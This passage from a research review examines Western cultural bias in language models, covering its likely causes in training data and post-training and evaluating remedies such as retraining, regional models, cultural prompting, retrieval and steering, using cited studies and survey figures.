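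The models also predicted that women would be more concerned than men in every racial group. That was true of white and Hispanic respondents, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. Only 105 respondents were Black, so this difference is uncertain. An earlier study, *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT models underestimated Black Americans' concern. Kim and colleagues found that the models slightly overestimated it on average, with errors in different directions for women and men.

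Li and Ji also found that simulated people's actions match their beliefs too closely. Among real people, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action (0.11). In GPT-4o mini's simulation, the correlation was 0.39. Campaigners who relied on such a simulation would probably overestimate how much changing people's minds would lead them to act.

The people misrepresented by these errors are themselves Western, so the errors are not a Western bias. But they make the result "closest to the United States" less informative, because a model can match the American average on climate change and still poorly reflect the views of Black men or very conservative voters.

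### Western remedies without Western opinions

A model can give the same answer as most people about a problem and still take its remedies from a few countries. The surveys therefore don't necessarily contradict the restoration audits and the study by van der Ven and colleagues, which found that chatbots relied on Western experts and recommended cautious solutions. One question in the Peoples' Climate Vote is how much a country should protect and restore nature, "for example, by planting trees or protecting wildlife". A model that answers "a lot" gives the same answer as 81 percent of the world. Asked how to do it, the same model might name an American professor, an international charity and a planting scheme that suits wet countries. The survey has no question about whose methods to use, so it can't detect this.

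Models may also agree with ideas that they rarely raise themselves. Majorities in every country surveyed want rich countries to give poorer ones more help with climate change, and most of the models Locatelli and colleagues tested gave favourable answers on the group of future-policy questions that includes this one. Yet the climate stories that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 left out unequal responsibility unless the prompt asked for it. Similarly, models score well on a German scale that includes limits to growth, but the chatbots in van der Ven and colleagues' study avoided solutions that would upset the economic order. These tests used different models, and none directly compared the ideas a model raises with those it agrees to, but together they suggest that the bias is more in which ideas a model raises.

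People in the poorest countries are often more concerned about the climate than Americans, which weakens the claim that chatbots impose a Western concern on the rest of the world. The survey results also weaken the claim that a model's environmental opinions follow from its developer's country. A model can lean towards Western publics on divorce and not on climate change, which counts against treating Western bias as a trait that appears on every subject. The results don't affect claims about whom chatbots cite or blame.

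A Western lean might still appear when questions mention the costs of climate policies. *The public's views on climate policies in seven large global south countries* reports that people in those countries agree that climate change is urgent but give climate policies much lower priority when the questions mention trade-offs. The Peoples' Climate Vote doesn't mention costs, but Li and Yu's survey did. In that survey, a third of fund managers refused to give up any investment returns for better environmental and social results, while none of the ten models refused. But giving up investment returns is very different from paying more for diesel in a village, so this result is little help in judging how well the models' priorities would fit poorer countries.

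The survey of seven countries also found broad support for renewable-energy subsidies and research into clean technology. The chatbots that van der Ven and colleagues tested usually recommended greener technology, among other solutions. An answer that cites only Western experts can therefore still propose something that many people in the Global South want.

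## What produces the Western bias, and does further training reduce it?

Developers rarely publish what text they train a model on or who rates its answers, so researchers look for the causes of the Western bias indirectly. They compare how well a model's answers match views in different countries, compare versions of a model from different stages of training, or train a model further and see what changes. Further training gives the strongest evidence because researchers control the supposed cause.

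### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation is the mix of languages and countries in the training text. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) gives as the clearest mismatch Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and very little online text, and Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and far more text. The paper classes 27 percent of the world's 7,613 languages as "Invisible Giants", strong among their speakers but nearly absent online. "Giants" is an exaggeration for many of them, because a language only has to be above the median in strength to qualify, and about half of all languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers.

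Countries that share a language don't get equal coverage either. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) labelled the places mentioned in samples from CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. In Spanish-language texts with cultural content, 32 percent of the places were in Spain and 13 percent in Mexico, which has more than twice as many people. If training text is the main cause of the bias, models should be closer to the values of countries that publish more online, and adding text from a country should move answers towards that country's values.

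A second possible cause is post-training, where a company chooses who rates the answers and by what rules. If so, the bias should appear or grow between the raw model and the finished chatbot. A study by Rozado found roughly this pattern for American politics, where most chatbots gave left-leaning answers and the raw models gave fairly neutral ones. But raw models often answer questionnaires almost at random, which also looks neutral.

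English could also dominate inside a multilingual model. Its answers would then reflect much the same values in every language, and extra training in Hindi would improve its Hindi more than it changed those values.

The fourth possible cause is the unequal scholarly record. It could explain why chatbots name American experts on restoring land, but it can hardly explain why they favour personal choice in marriage. None of the retraining experiments described below tests this cause.

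These causes are hard to separate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's home region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts probably make up an unusually large share of its training data. If its opinions differ from Claude's, any of these three factors could be the reason.

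### Is it Westernness or wealth?

In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tested which features of a country predict how closely a model's answers match that country's. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 World Values Survey (WVS) questions and measured how far its answers were from those of 64 countries and territories. They then scored each country on the five WEIRD traits (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and used a regression to estimate the effect of each score while holding the others constant.

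Only two of the five scores, national income per head (coefficient −0.47) and being Western (−0.32), had a clear effect of their own. A negative coefficient means a smaller distance from the model. Qi and colleagues conclude that wealth predicts closeness to the model better than Westernness does.

But the two coefficients are not directly comparable. The income coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation of income. The researchers coded Western countries as +1 and non-Western countries as −1, so the difference between them is twice the coefficient, or 0.64. Which factor matters more depends on the size of the income gap.

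A second analysis better supports the role of wealth. It grouped countries by how well the model matched them on each question when told to answer as someone from that country. One group contained the English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America. Another contained the major East Asian societies and Russia, and the model matched it about equally well. The model matched the remaining countries, which were poorer on average, less well.

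Qi and colleagues tested whether training text explains the pattern, using three rough measures of how much of that text a country contributes: the number of internet users, the share of the population online, and Freedom House's rating of internet freedom. Censorship and blocked sites lower the freedom rating, so it partly reflects whether people can publish what they think. Only this rating explained a significant part of the pattern, about a quarter of the effect of wealth and a third of the effect of being Western.

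This only weakly supports the text explanation. The number of internet users, the closest measure of text volume, had no relation to the match. The East Asian and Russian group matched well without having especially free internet. A high internet-freedom rating could also reflect where developers recruit raters, since Qi and colleagues suggest they may recruit more in countries with free internet. The study covers one old model, which the researchers chose because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more often and gave probabilities too extreme to compare with survey percentages.

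### State media in the training text

A study of propaganda provides more direct evidence that training text changes chatbots' answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched the training dataset CulturaX for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. By comparing five-word sequences, they found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent. The share was as high as 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this news 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text, so their developers had probably trained them on it too.

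The researchers then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, further on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

To see whether commercial models showed the same pattern, the researchers asked them the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of the comparisons, compared with about 50 percent expected if language made no difference.

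Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries where one language is dominant. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models about 135 political questions per country, in English and in the local language, and had a model judge which answer was more positive. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government. In countries with a very free press, language made little difference. The link with press freedom is only a correlation, since countries without a free press differ from the others in many other ways.

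The researchers have since added nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to their *Cross-National Audit* page, the new analysis drops any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original treated refusals like other answers. This change matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused a third of the questions.

These results show that even a small amount of text can change what a model says about politics, at least when it comes last in training. The same 6,400 documents would probably have had less effect if they had been mixed into the rest of the training data. The results aren't evidence of a Western bias, since the text moved answers towards the Chinese government's view. But the effect spread between languages, which makes it more plausible that English text affects answers in other languages.

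### How post-training enlarges a majority

A model can also end up more one-sided than its training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three raw models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these answers, varying one group's share of the examples from 0 to 100 percent in ten-point steps.

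On the questions covered in training, all the models became more one-sided than their data. If 70 percent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a model would give that answer on more than 70 percent of the questions. The preference also carried over, less strongly, to questions outside the training data. When the models reasoned before answering, they stayed close to the proportions in the data.

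A model that has to guess individual people's answers might exaggerate a majority because it will be right more often if it always gives the most common answer. Suppose 60 percent of people answer "yes" and 40 percent "no". A model that says "yes" 60 percent of the time will be right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always says "yes" will be right 60 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues still saw the exaggeration when they compared full answer probabilities, so it isn't only a result of counting each model's top answer.

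A modest surplus of Western examples could therefore produce a strongly Western model. The experiment doesn't show that this has happened, because all the groups were American and the models only picked numbered options.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed a preference if the new example answers were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one, left most of the preference in place. Cancelling a strong preference with DPO required a clear majority of examples from the other side.

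The preferences also passed to smaller models that learned from the trained models' outputs, even when those outputs contained no opinion questions. This might help explain why Chinese models lean Western on surveys, if their developers trained them partly on text from American models, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

*Value Drifts* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values and that ordinary preference training changes them little. In the OLMo models that so often named Japan or the United States, the largest jump also came during supervised fine-tuning.

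Sahu and colleagues propose a different problem with post-training, which is that its data contains too little culture of any kind. They had a model label 5.6 million texts and found cultural content in 65 percent of the pretraining sample, but in only 12 percent of a set of example instructions, 18 percent of a preference dataset and 0.8 percent of a set of reasoning problems. The drop is probably exaggerated, because they labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from post-training. Human reviewers also agreed poorly on what counted as cultural. The lack of cultural content may better explain why a model loses local knowledge than why it gains Western values, since a maths problem without any culture in it isn't Western.

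### Retraining on survey answers

If missing or unbalanced data causes the Western bias, adding the right data should reduce it. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* with one survey question, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer in the World Values Survey is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States.

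The researchers tested Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was not in the latest completed wave of the survey. Each model answered 100 times for each of 63 kinds of people, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They then measured the Wasserstein distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between each model's answers and those of the real group.

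No model matched its home country best. Qwen's answers were furthest from those of Chinese people (0.436), because it usually answered 7 or 8 even for them. Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone. Bielik distinguished between the countries better but understated how religious Americans are. For the American men described above, 90 percent of its answers were 5, whereas 37 percent of the real men answered 10.

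The researchers then retrained Bielik and Qwen, each on the five groups it had matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The training data was each group's most common answer to each of about 200 or more other survey questions, none about religion. They trained a small add-on to each model, which took less than 15 minutes, and asked the question about God again. The table shows the average change in distance, so a minus sign means a better match.

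| People the model answered for | Bielik, trained on American groups | Qwen, trained on Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five of its targets, and its distance from the American men fell from 0.365 to 0.289. But the training also made its answers more religious for almost everyone, including secular Chinese people. Its distance from Chinese men over 65 with little education more than tripled, and the five groups it matched worst after training were all Chinese.

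Czolgowski and Iyasele found no statistically significant change across the groups they had not targeted. But their figures imply that the retrained Bielik model was slightly worse overall, with its average distance over all 63 groups rising from about 0.23 to 0.245.

Qwen got worse on four of its five targets and barely changed on the fifth. The researchers suspect that its earlier post-training had rewarded respectful answers about religion, which would make the model hard to shift towards secular ones. They had no version of Qwen without that post-training to compare it with, and the model's small size could also explain the result.

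The experiment provides little evidence that further training reduces Western bias, since the successful run moved the answers of Bielik, a Polish model, closer to those of Americans, and the run meant to move a model closer to Chinese people failed. It also doesn't show that Bielik learned anything about American religion. The training examples used the same format as the test, with a number as the answer, so the model may simply have learned to give higher numbers. Neither model wrote any free-form answers.

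Larger gains on more questions can also be misleading. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, retrained six small models on WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States, then tested them against different respondents' answers to the same 31 questions. The match with people's answers improved in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

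They also measured how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9 on this measure. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards. The retrained models matched people better by giving nearly everyone the same popular answer. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data didn't prevent this.

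A chatbot can therefore score better on a survey while losing the cultural differences that the training was supposed to teach. If it gave a Nigerian and a New Zealander identical advice, it would be little improvement, even if the advice were less Western than before.

### Training on written answers

Preference ratings are a more natural way to change how a chatbot writes, but raters can only choose from the answers they are shown. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one rater might prefer a reply that mentions faith and another a secular one. If all the replies shown are secular, the model can't learn the first rater's preference for mentioning faith from their choice.

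Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that candidate answers are usually similar. They had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between answers to everyday requests, and had 21 models write their own answers. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. People's choices varied widely in every country and averaged near the middle, so the models didn't match the American public either.

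When a model wrote four answers to the same request, the set included one with traditional values only 15 percent of the time and one with survival values 30 percent. When the researchers instead asked for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single prompt, the shares rose to 60 and 53 percent. This suggests that the models could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

The researchers used both kinds of candidates to train two Llama models towards each of the four values on the Inglehart-Welzel map. With ordinary candidates, a judge preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's about half the time, as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the more varied candidates, the judge preferred the retrained model's answers about 70 to 90 percent of the time. This difference may also explain why *Value Drifts* found that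 ordinary preference training changes so little.

This is the best evidence here that training can change the values in free-written answers. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly. GPT-4o's choices matched human labels in 86 percent of comparisons for traditional and secular values and 78 percent for survival and self-expression. The experiments also aimed to make a model more traditional or more secular, not to match any country's values. The team has published 233,319 ratings by people in the five countries, but these experiments didn't use them.

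Selecting the "cultural" part of existing training data worked less well. Sahu and colleagues retrained Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, only on examples labelled as cultural. Its score on NormAd, a test of etiquette in different countries, rose from 70.8 to 71.0 percent. Its score on everyday cultural knowledge fell from 32.8 to 32.0, and its score in maths from 60.1 to 55.1. One likely reason is that the researchers had made the data multilingual by translating English prompts into 66 languages, and translation doesn't add questions that Swahili speakers would ask but English speakers wouldn't.

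Keeping all the data and labelling the examples by culture, place and subject worked better. Compared with the same training without labels, the etiquette score rose from 65.4 to 73.4 percent and the score on a test of stereotypes rose from 41.3 to 47.3, while the cultural knowledge score fell by one point. All of these tests have right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the model's advice became less Western.

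*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) reports that training on a new preference dataset, ArabPref, led to more culturally appropriate behaviour than training on existing datasets. The study also treats Arab countries separately, because an average across them could hide that a model suits Egypt but not Morocco.

### Models built for one region

Regional models are the most ambitious version of this remedy. Developers in India, the Gulf and elsewhere train models on large amounts of local-language text and often promote them as culturally aware. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones, including GPT-4o. It compared them on the WVS map, on 94 opinion questions that Indians and Americans answer differently, and on tests of cultural knowledge and etiquette.

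The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones, and some were further away than the global model their developers had started from. Agarwal and colleagues also report that an average American's answers were closer to Indian values than any Indian model's answers were. But models are often further from every country than countries are from each other, so comparing the Indian models with the global ones is more informative.

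Arabic models have done no better. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared Jais-2-8B, a model for Arabic speakers, with four global models on data from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. When asked what people there think, Jais scored −0.022 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.036 for Claude, 0.088 for Qwen, 0.114 for GPT-5.4 and 0.121 for Gemini. All the scores are low, and Jais is probably much smaller than most of the other models. AceGPT-7B, the other Arabic-trained model in these studies, refused too many survey questions to be placed reliably on the map.

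These failures count against the idea that more text in a language is enough to teach a model the values of that language's speakers, but they don't rule out training text as a cause. Some of the Indian models were global models with extra training, so most of what they had learned came from elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text about Indian culture, especially in pretraining. The content of the text may also matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on Japanese moral norms in English did better than one trained on Western norms in Japanese.

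Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to use suggestions from an Indian or a global model while writing about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and while emailing their boss to request a holiday. The Indian model's suggestions, like the global model's, made the writing more Western or more exotic, as if for foreign readers.

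## Does telling a model which culture to answer for make its answers more accurate?

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or culture. Users can do this without retraining the model. It usually moves the model's answers to survey questions closer to those of people in the named country, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence about how it affects written advice.

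Suppose a user asks, "My brother wants me to help pay for his wedding. Should I?" A default answer might tell the user to check their budget, agree on a limit and remember that it's fine to say no. If the user adds "I live in Jordan", the answer may give amounts in dinars, mention long guest lists and explain that families there often share the cost. But if it still ends with the same advice about limits and saying no, it reflects the same values despite the local details. The explanation can even make the answer sound more like an outsider's, since a Jordanian already knows how Jordanian families behave.

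A user who writes "I live in Jordan" is asking for advice that suits someone there. With "Answer as an average Jordanian", the user is requesting an imitation, which could be accurate and still be poor advice for them. Most tests use the imitation prompt with survey questions, because researchers can then compare the model's answers with those of real people.

### Closer to most countries, further from some

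Tao and colleagues put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to their OpenAI models again for 107 countries and territories, this time describing the respondent as an average human being born and living in a specific place, for example Jordan. The average distance between the model and the real country fell from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4, from 2.71 to 1.77 for GPT-4-turbo and from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o. Each of these three models moved closer to between 71 and 81 percent of the countries. GPT-3 also moved closer to 80 percent of them, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11, so the share of countries for which a model improves is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

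For the rest, naming the country didn't help or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The match with Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra worsened by similar amounts, and the distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. Some loss was likely for Finland because GPT-4o started so close, but that alone can't explain a rise of more than two units.

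Distance alone doesn't show what went wrong with Finland. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, tested eight models on eight countries and checked the direction of each move as well as the distance. The two measures sometimes gave different results. Suppose a model starts two units to the right of a country on the map, at the same height. If it moves 4.5 units left, it goes in exactly the right direction but ends up further away, at 2.5 units. If it moves one unit left and 1.2 units up, it ends up closer, at about 1.6 units, but its position on the traditional-secular axis is no longer correct.

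Rajesh also tried hinting at the culture with personal names instead of stating the country. Names changed the answers, but less reliably than a stated country did. In ordinary use, someone who pastes in an email signed "Fatima" gives the model such a hint without meaning to.

Naming the country also works better than switching language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) put 63 survey questions in 11 languages to ten models from 2023 and 2024, collecting 332,640 answers. Asking for an Iranian person's perspective, for example, improved the match with Iranians more than asking in Persian did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Under every kind of prompt, the models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Similarly, in Khan and colleagues' steerability test, models answering as a given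 nationality were still much further from real populations than those populations were from each other.

### Letting software write the prompt

"You are a citizen of Jordan" is only one way to name a country, and a different instruction might work better. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) used software to search for one. A language model proposes several versions of the instruction, and the model under test answers the ten map questions with each version for a set of training countries. The software keeps the versions that bring the answers closest to the survey results, then repeats the process. The researchers tested the best instruction on countries that the software hadn't used.

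The table shows the average distance from the real countries for five open models. The last column gives the results for the search method that worked best overall, with a large model proposing the instructions.

| Model | No country named | Country named by hand | Automatically written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
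| gpt-oss-20b | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

A handwritten sentence naming the country helped every model, so Tao and colleagues' result isn't limited to OpenAI's closed models. The automatic prompt did better than the handwritten sentence for four of the five models but worse for Llama 3.3. When a small model proposed the instructions, Gemma and gpt-oss-20b did worse than with the handwritten sentence.

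The software was tested on new countries, but with the same ten questions it had used to find high-scoring wording. Nobody has checked whether that wording would improve answers to other questions, such as one about a brother's wedding. Eren and colleagues also point out that a closer match on a two-axis map doesn't guarantee appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing.

Asking a model to play any role, even one unrelated to culture, might change its answers. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check by having the same five models answer as people in 234 occupations, from accountant to pipefitter. The answers shifted, but mostly stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map. Answers given as auditors and risk analysts moved towards the secular values typical of East Asia, those given as pastors towards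 tradition, and those given as police officers and judges away from self-expression. Hardly any occupation brought answers close to those of the African and Islamic countries. Models can reach that part of the map when the prompt names one of those countries, so naming a country has an effect beyond that of assigning a role.

These positions have not been checked against a survey of real pastors and auditors, so they show which values the models associate with each job, but not whether those associations are accurate. Companies often tell a chatbot to act as an accountant or a nurse, and this evidence suggests that such an instruction leaves the Western default largely in place.

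### Where a country is and how it got there

Those tests mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries, using the same ten survey indicators. The prompt asked what share of a country's adults would choose each option, rather than asking for one person's answer.

On this study's version of the map, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' latest survey positions, a larger error than placing every country at the centre would give. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen), a drop of more than 60 percent for each model. In Tao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's distance fell by only about 35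 percent.

Newer models may be better at this, but the task was also easier because they estimated percentages, which can describe a divided country, instead of playing an average citizen, who has to pick a side. The World Values Survey (WVS) publishes its results, so the models may also have learned some of these positions directly. In Eriksson and colleagues' test of everyday norms, equally recent models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size, which suggests that the accuracy doesn't extend to everything about a country.

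Naming the country did not remove all of the bias. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, and Gemini was the exception. The error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40), with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also among the five worst. Most of the places with the largest errors have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data does not obviously explain them.

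The models did much worse on change over time. For the 36 countries whose values had measurably moved since about 1999, the researchers checked which survey each model's answers matched best. The latest survey was the best match for only 36 percent of these countries with Claude, 42 percent with GPT-5.5 and about 57 percent with the other two models. On average, the best match was between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7 years (Claude) older than the country's latest survey, which was itself from between 2017 and 2023. Putting the survey year in the prompt made almost no difference.

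The researchers then asked about each country in each survey year and compared the country's predicted path across the map with its real one. The models usually predicted roughly the right direction. But nearly all the countries had become more secular and more self-expressive, so a model could do well by predicting that change for every country. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the periods, for example comparing a model's predicted change for 2005 to 2012 with the real change from 2012 to 2017. If a model had the timing right, shuffling should make the match worse. Only Gemini passed this test in every version of the analysis.

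In the ten countries with a clear, steady trend, the typical model reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the real change. In six countries, including India, Jordan and Zimbabwe, the trend had reversed. Four models were tested on each of these six reversals, and they reproduced four of the 24. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe reversed at the right time, but the shift was only 19 percent as large as the real one.

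A model may present the views a society held at one time as its permanent character, as a stereotype does. This is a bigger concern than being a few years out of date, which would still leave advice about a wedding usable.

### The reporter who stays a foreigner

Naming a country in a prompt is not enough to make a model write from a local standpoint. Every prompt in Wan and colleagues' InsideOut test names one, yet models wrote as outsiders in most of the interview scripts for places such as Papua New Guinea. A typical prompt tells the model that it is a journalist interviewing Chipo, a 30-year-old dancer, about Zambian culture in Zambia. The researchers combined four such templates with different names, ages and jobs to make 400 prompts for each of ten countries.

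OpenAI's o4-mini then judged whether the language in each script suggested that the interviewer was outside the interviewee's culture. Two students who labelled 100 scripts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60), and agreement among the students and o4-mini was 0.53. Any single label is therefore doubtful, but errors of that size can't explain the wide gap between the American scripts and those for Papua New Guinea.

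Wan and colleagues measured bias in two ways. One is the standard deviation of the outsider share across the ten countries. The other is the gap between the American share and the average for the other nine. They tried four ways to reduce both, besides the unsuccessful attempt to add Wikipedia and Reddit passages:

- Written guidelines in the prompt told the model to avoid assumptions and stereotypes and to ask open, factual questions.
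- A single model criticised its own script against such guidelines and rewrote it.
- One copy of the model criticised the script and another rewrote it.
- A planning loop criticised the script, listed changes and rewrote it up to three times. The researchers report results for this only with GPT-4o.

Self-criticism reduced the gap by an average of 61 percent, and the critic and rewriter pair reduced it by 63 percent. The planning loop reduced GPT-4o's gap by 78 percent. Wan and colleagues conclude that these methods work better than guidelines alone. That is true on average, but on Llama, guidelines alone left a gap of 11 points, while the critic and rewriter left 22.

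The outsider shares are less encouraging. The table shows them for a sample of 500 prompts, before and after the critic and rewriter worked on the scripts.

| Model | US scripts, before | US scripts, after | Other nine countries, before | Other nine countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 66% | 56% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 65% | 56% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 52% | 58% | 67% |
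| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 82% | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 30% | 64% | 58% | 79% |

In all five models, the gap shrank because the models usually wrote the reporter as a foreigner in the United States too. The guidelines probably caused this, since a journalist who assumes nothing and asks for basic facts will often sound like a visitor, and the judge looked only for signs of that. The revised scripts may well be fairer or more informative, but the test didn't measure either quality. The obvious alternative is to tell the model that the reporter is Zambian too, but none of the methods did this.

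### Local sources, debating models and the missing environmental tests

A different remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a database or the web for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) treats both kinds of search as ways to improve cultural awareness, since retrieval has helped with other subjects that training covered poorly. Retrieval should help most when the model lacks a fact, such as a local rule or the name of a farming technique.

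When a model searches the web, the result depends on what the search returns. Kerche and colleagues point out that a model may miss relevant local information, or find it but lose the local perspective when using it. In their test in Latin America, AI services with web search drew on a smaller share of domestic news than ordinary search engines did. Adding "use sources from Peru" to the question might help, but the wording of the request and the sources behind the answer would both need checking.

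*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* tests a method in which copies of a model debate a question, each playing a person from a different culture. The copies look for common ground while keeping their remaining differences, and the method needs no training. The paper reports that the debate gave less biased answers than GPT-4o alone on a test in Chinese and English, and that the benefit carried over to an Arabic test. It also found that asking in Chinese merely shifted the bias towards East Asia.

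"Less biased" can mean culturally neutral here, because the judges could decide that an answer favoured no culture. Neutrality is a sensible goal for a question that doesn't specify a place, but it differs from giving a Jordanian an answer that suits Jordan, and the debate method could achieve one without the other. The debaters are also the same model under different cultural prompts, so any stereotypes of Arab opinion in the model's answers will carry over into the debate.

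No published study seems to have tested country prompts, retrieval or cooperating models on written answers about the environment. The closest is survey work by Locatelli and colleagues, in which telling a model to answer as a typical citizen of a given country often, but not always, brought its climate opinions closer to those held in that country.

Researchers could easily test this by asking a chatbot how to restore degraded farmland, asking again with "I farm in northern Burkina Faso" added, and coding both sets of answers for sources, causes and solutions. Naming the country might well be enough to get answers that mention zaï pits, which are well documented. It is unclear whether the answers would also mention the colonial forest laws, or only add a local technique to the same account of overgrazing and population growth.

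### Does a named culture invite stereotypes?

A model that knows only a user's country may fill in the rest with clichés. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* tested this with 24 short-story prompts in five languages. For each prompt, models wrote 30 stories with a line such as "I live in Turkey" and 30 without it. The researchers then scored how similar in content the stories from the same prompt were, with a higher score meaning less variety.

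Naming the country in the prompt made the stories more alike in all five of the 2024 models tested. In Gemma 2 27B, the average similarity rose from 0.333 to 0.359. A judge model also rated the stories as more stereotypical when the prompt named the country. Two things weaken this evidence. GPT-4o's average similarity rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance. Thirty stories set in Turkey will also share Turkish names and places, which makes them more alike without making them clichéd. Gemma 2 9B is the only model with figures for each language, and its largest increase came from adding "I live in the United States" to English prompts. Naming a country therefore seems to narrow a model's writing even when it isn't a country the model has little information about.

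The same researchers tried to get local answers without this side effect by changing the model's internal calculations. They ran questions with and without the user's country, averaged the difference in the model's internal numbers, and added that average to the numbers while the model answered a question that named no country. The resulting stories were more varied than those from a prompt naming the country, and the judge found them less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture.

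But this steering also produced fewer local answers than naming the country in the prompt. On a set of questions about real cultural practices, the model gave the local answer 75 percent of the time by default, 77 to 78 percent with steering and 86 percent when the prompt named the country. Some of the reduction in stereotypes may therefore come from adapting answers less to the culture. Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude can't use this kind of steering, because they can't access the model's internal numbers.

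Cultural prompting aims at a country's average view, so even an answer that represents the country accurately can mislead. A Jordanian woman who wants to live alone already knows what most of her neighbours would say. If "I live in Jordan" makes the chatbot give more weight to family approval, its answer moves closer to the survey and perhaps further from what she needs. Tao and colleagues' prompt also describes a person born and living in the same country, so we can infer little from their results about a Nigerian in Toronto or a Turkish family in Berlin.

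A user can avoid some of this by stating their circumstances instead of their culture. "My parents expect me to live at home until I marry, and I depend on them for money" gives a model much more information than "I'm Jordanian". No study here compares the two kinds of prompt, but the advice is low-risk.

### Who has to do the explaining

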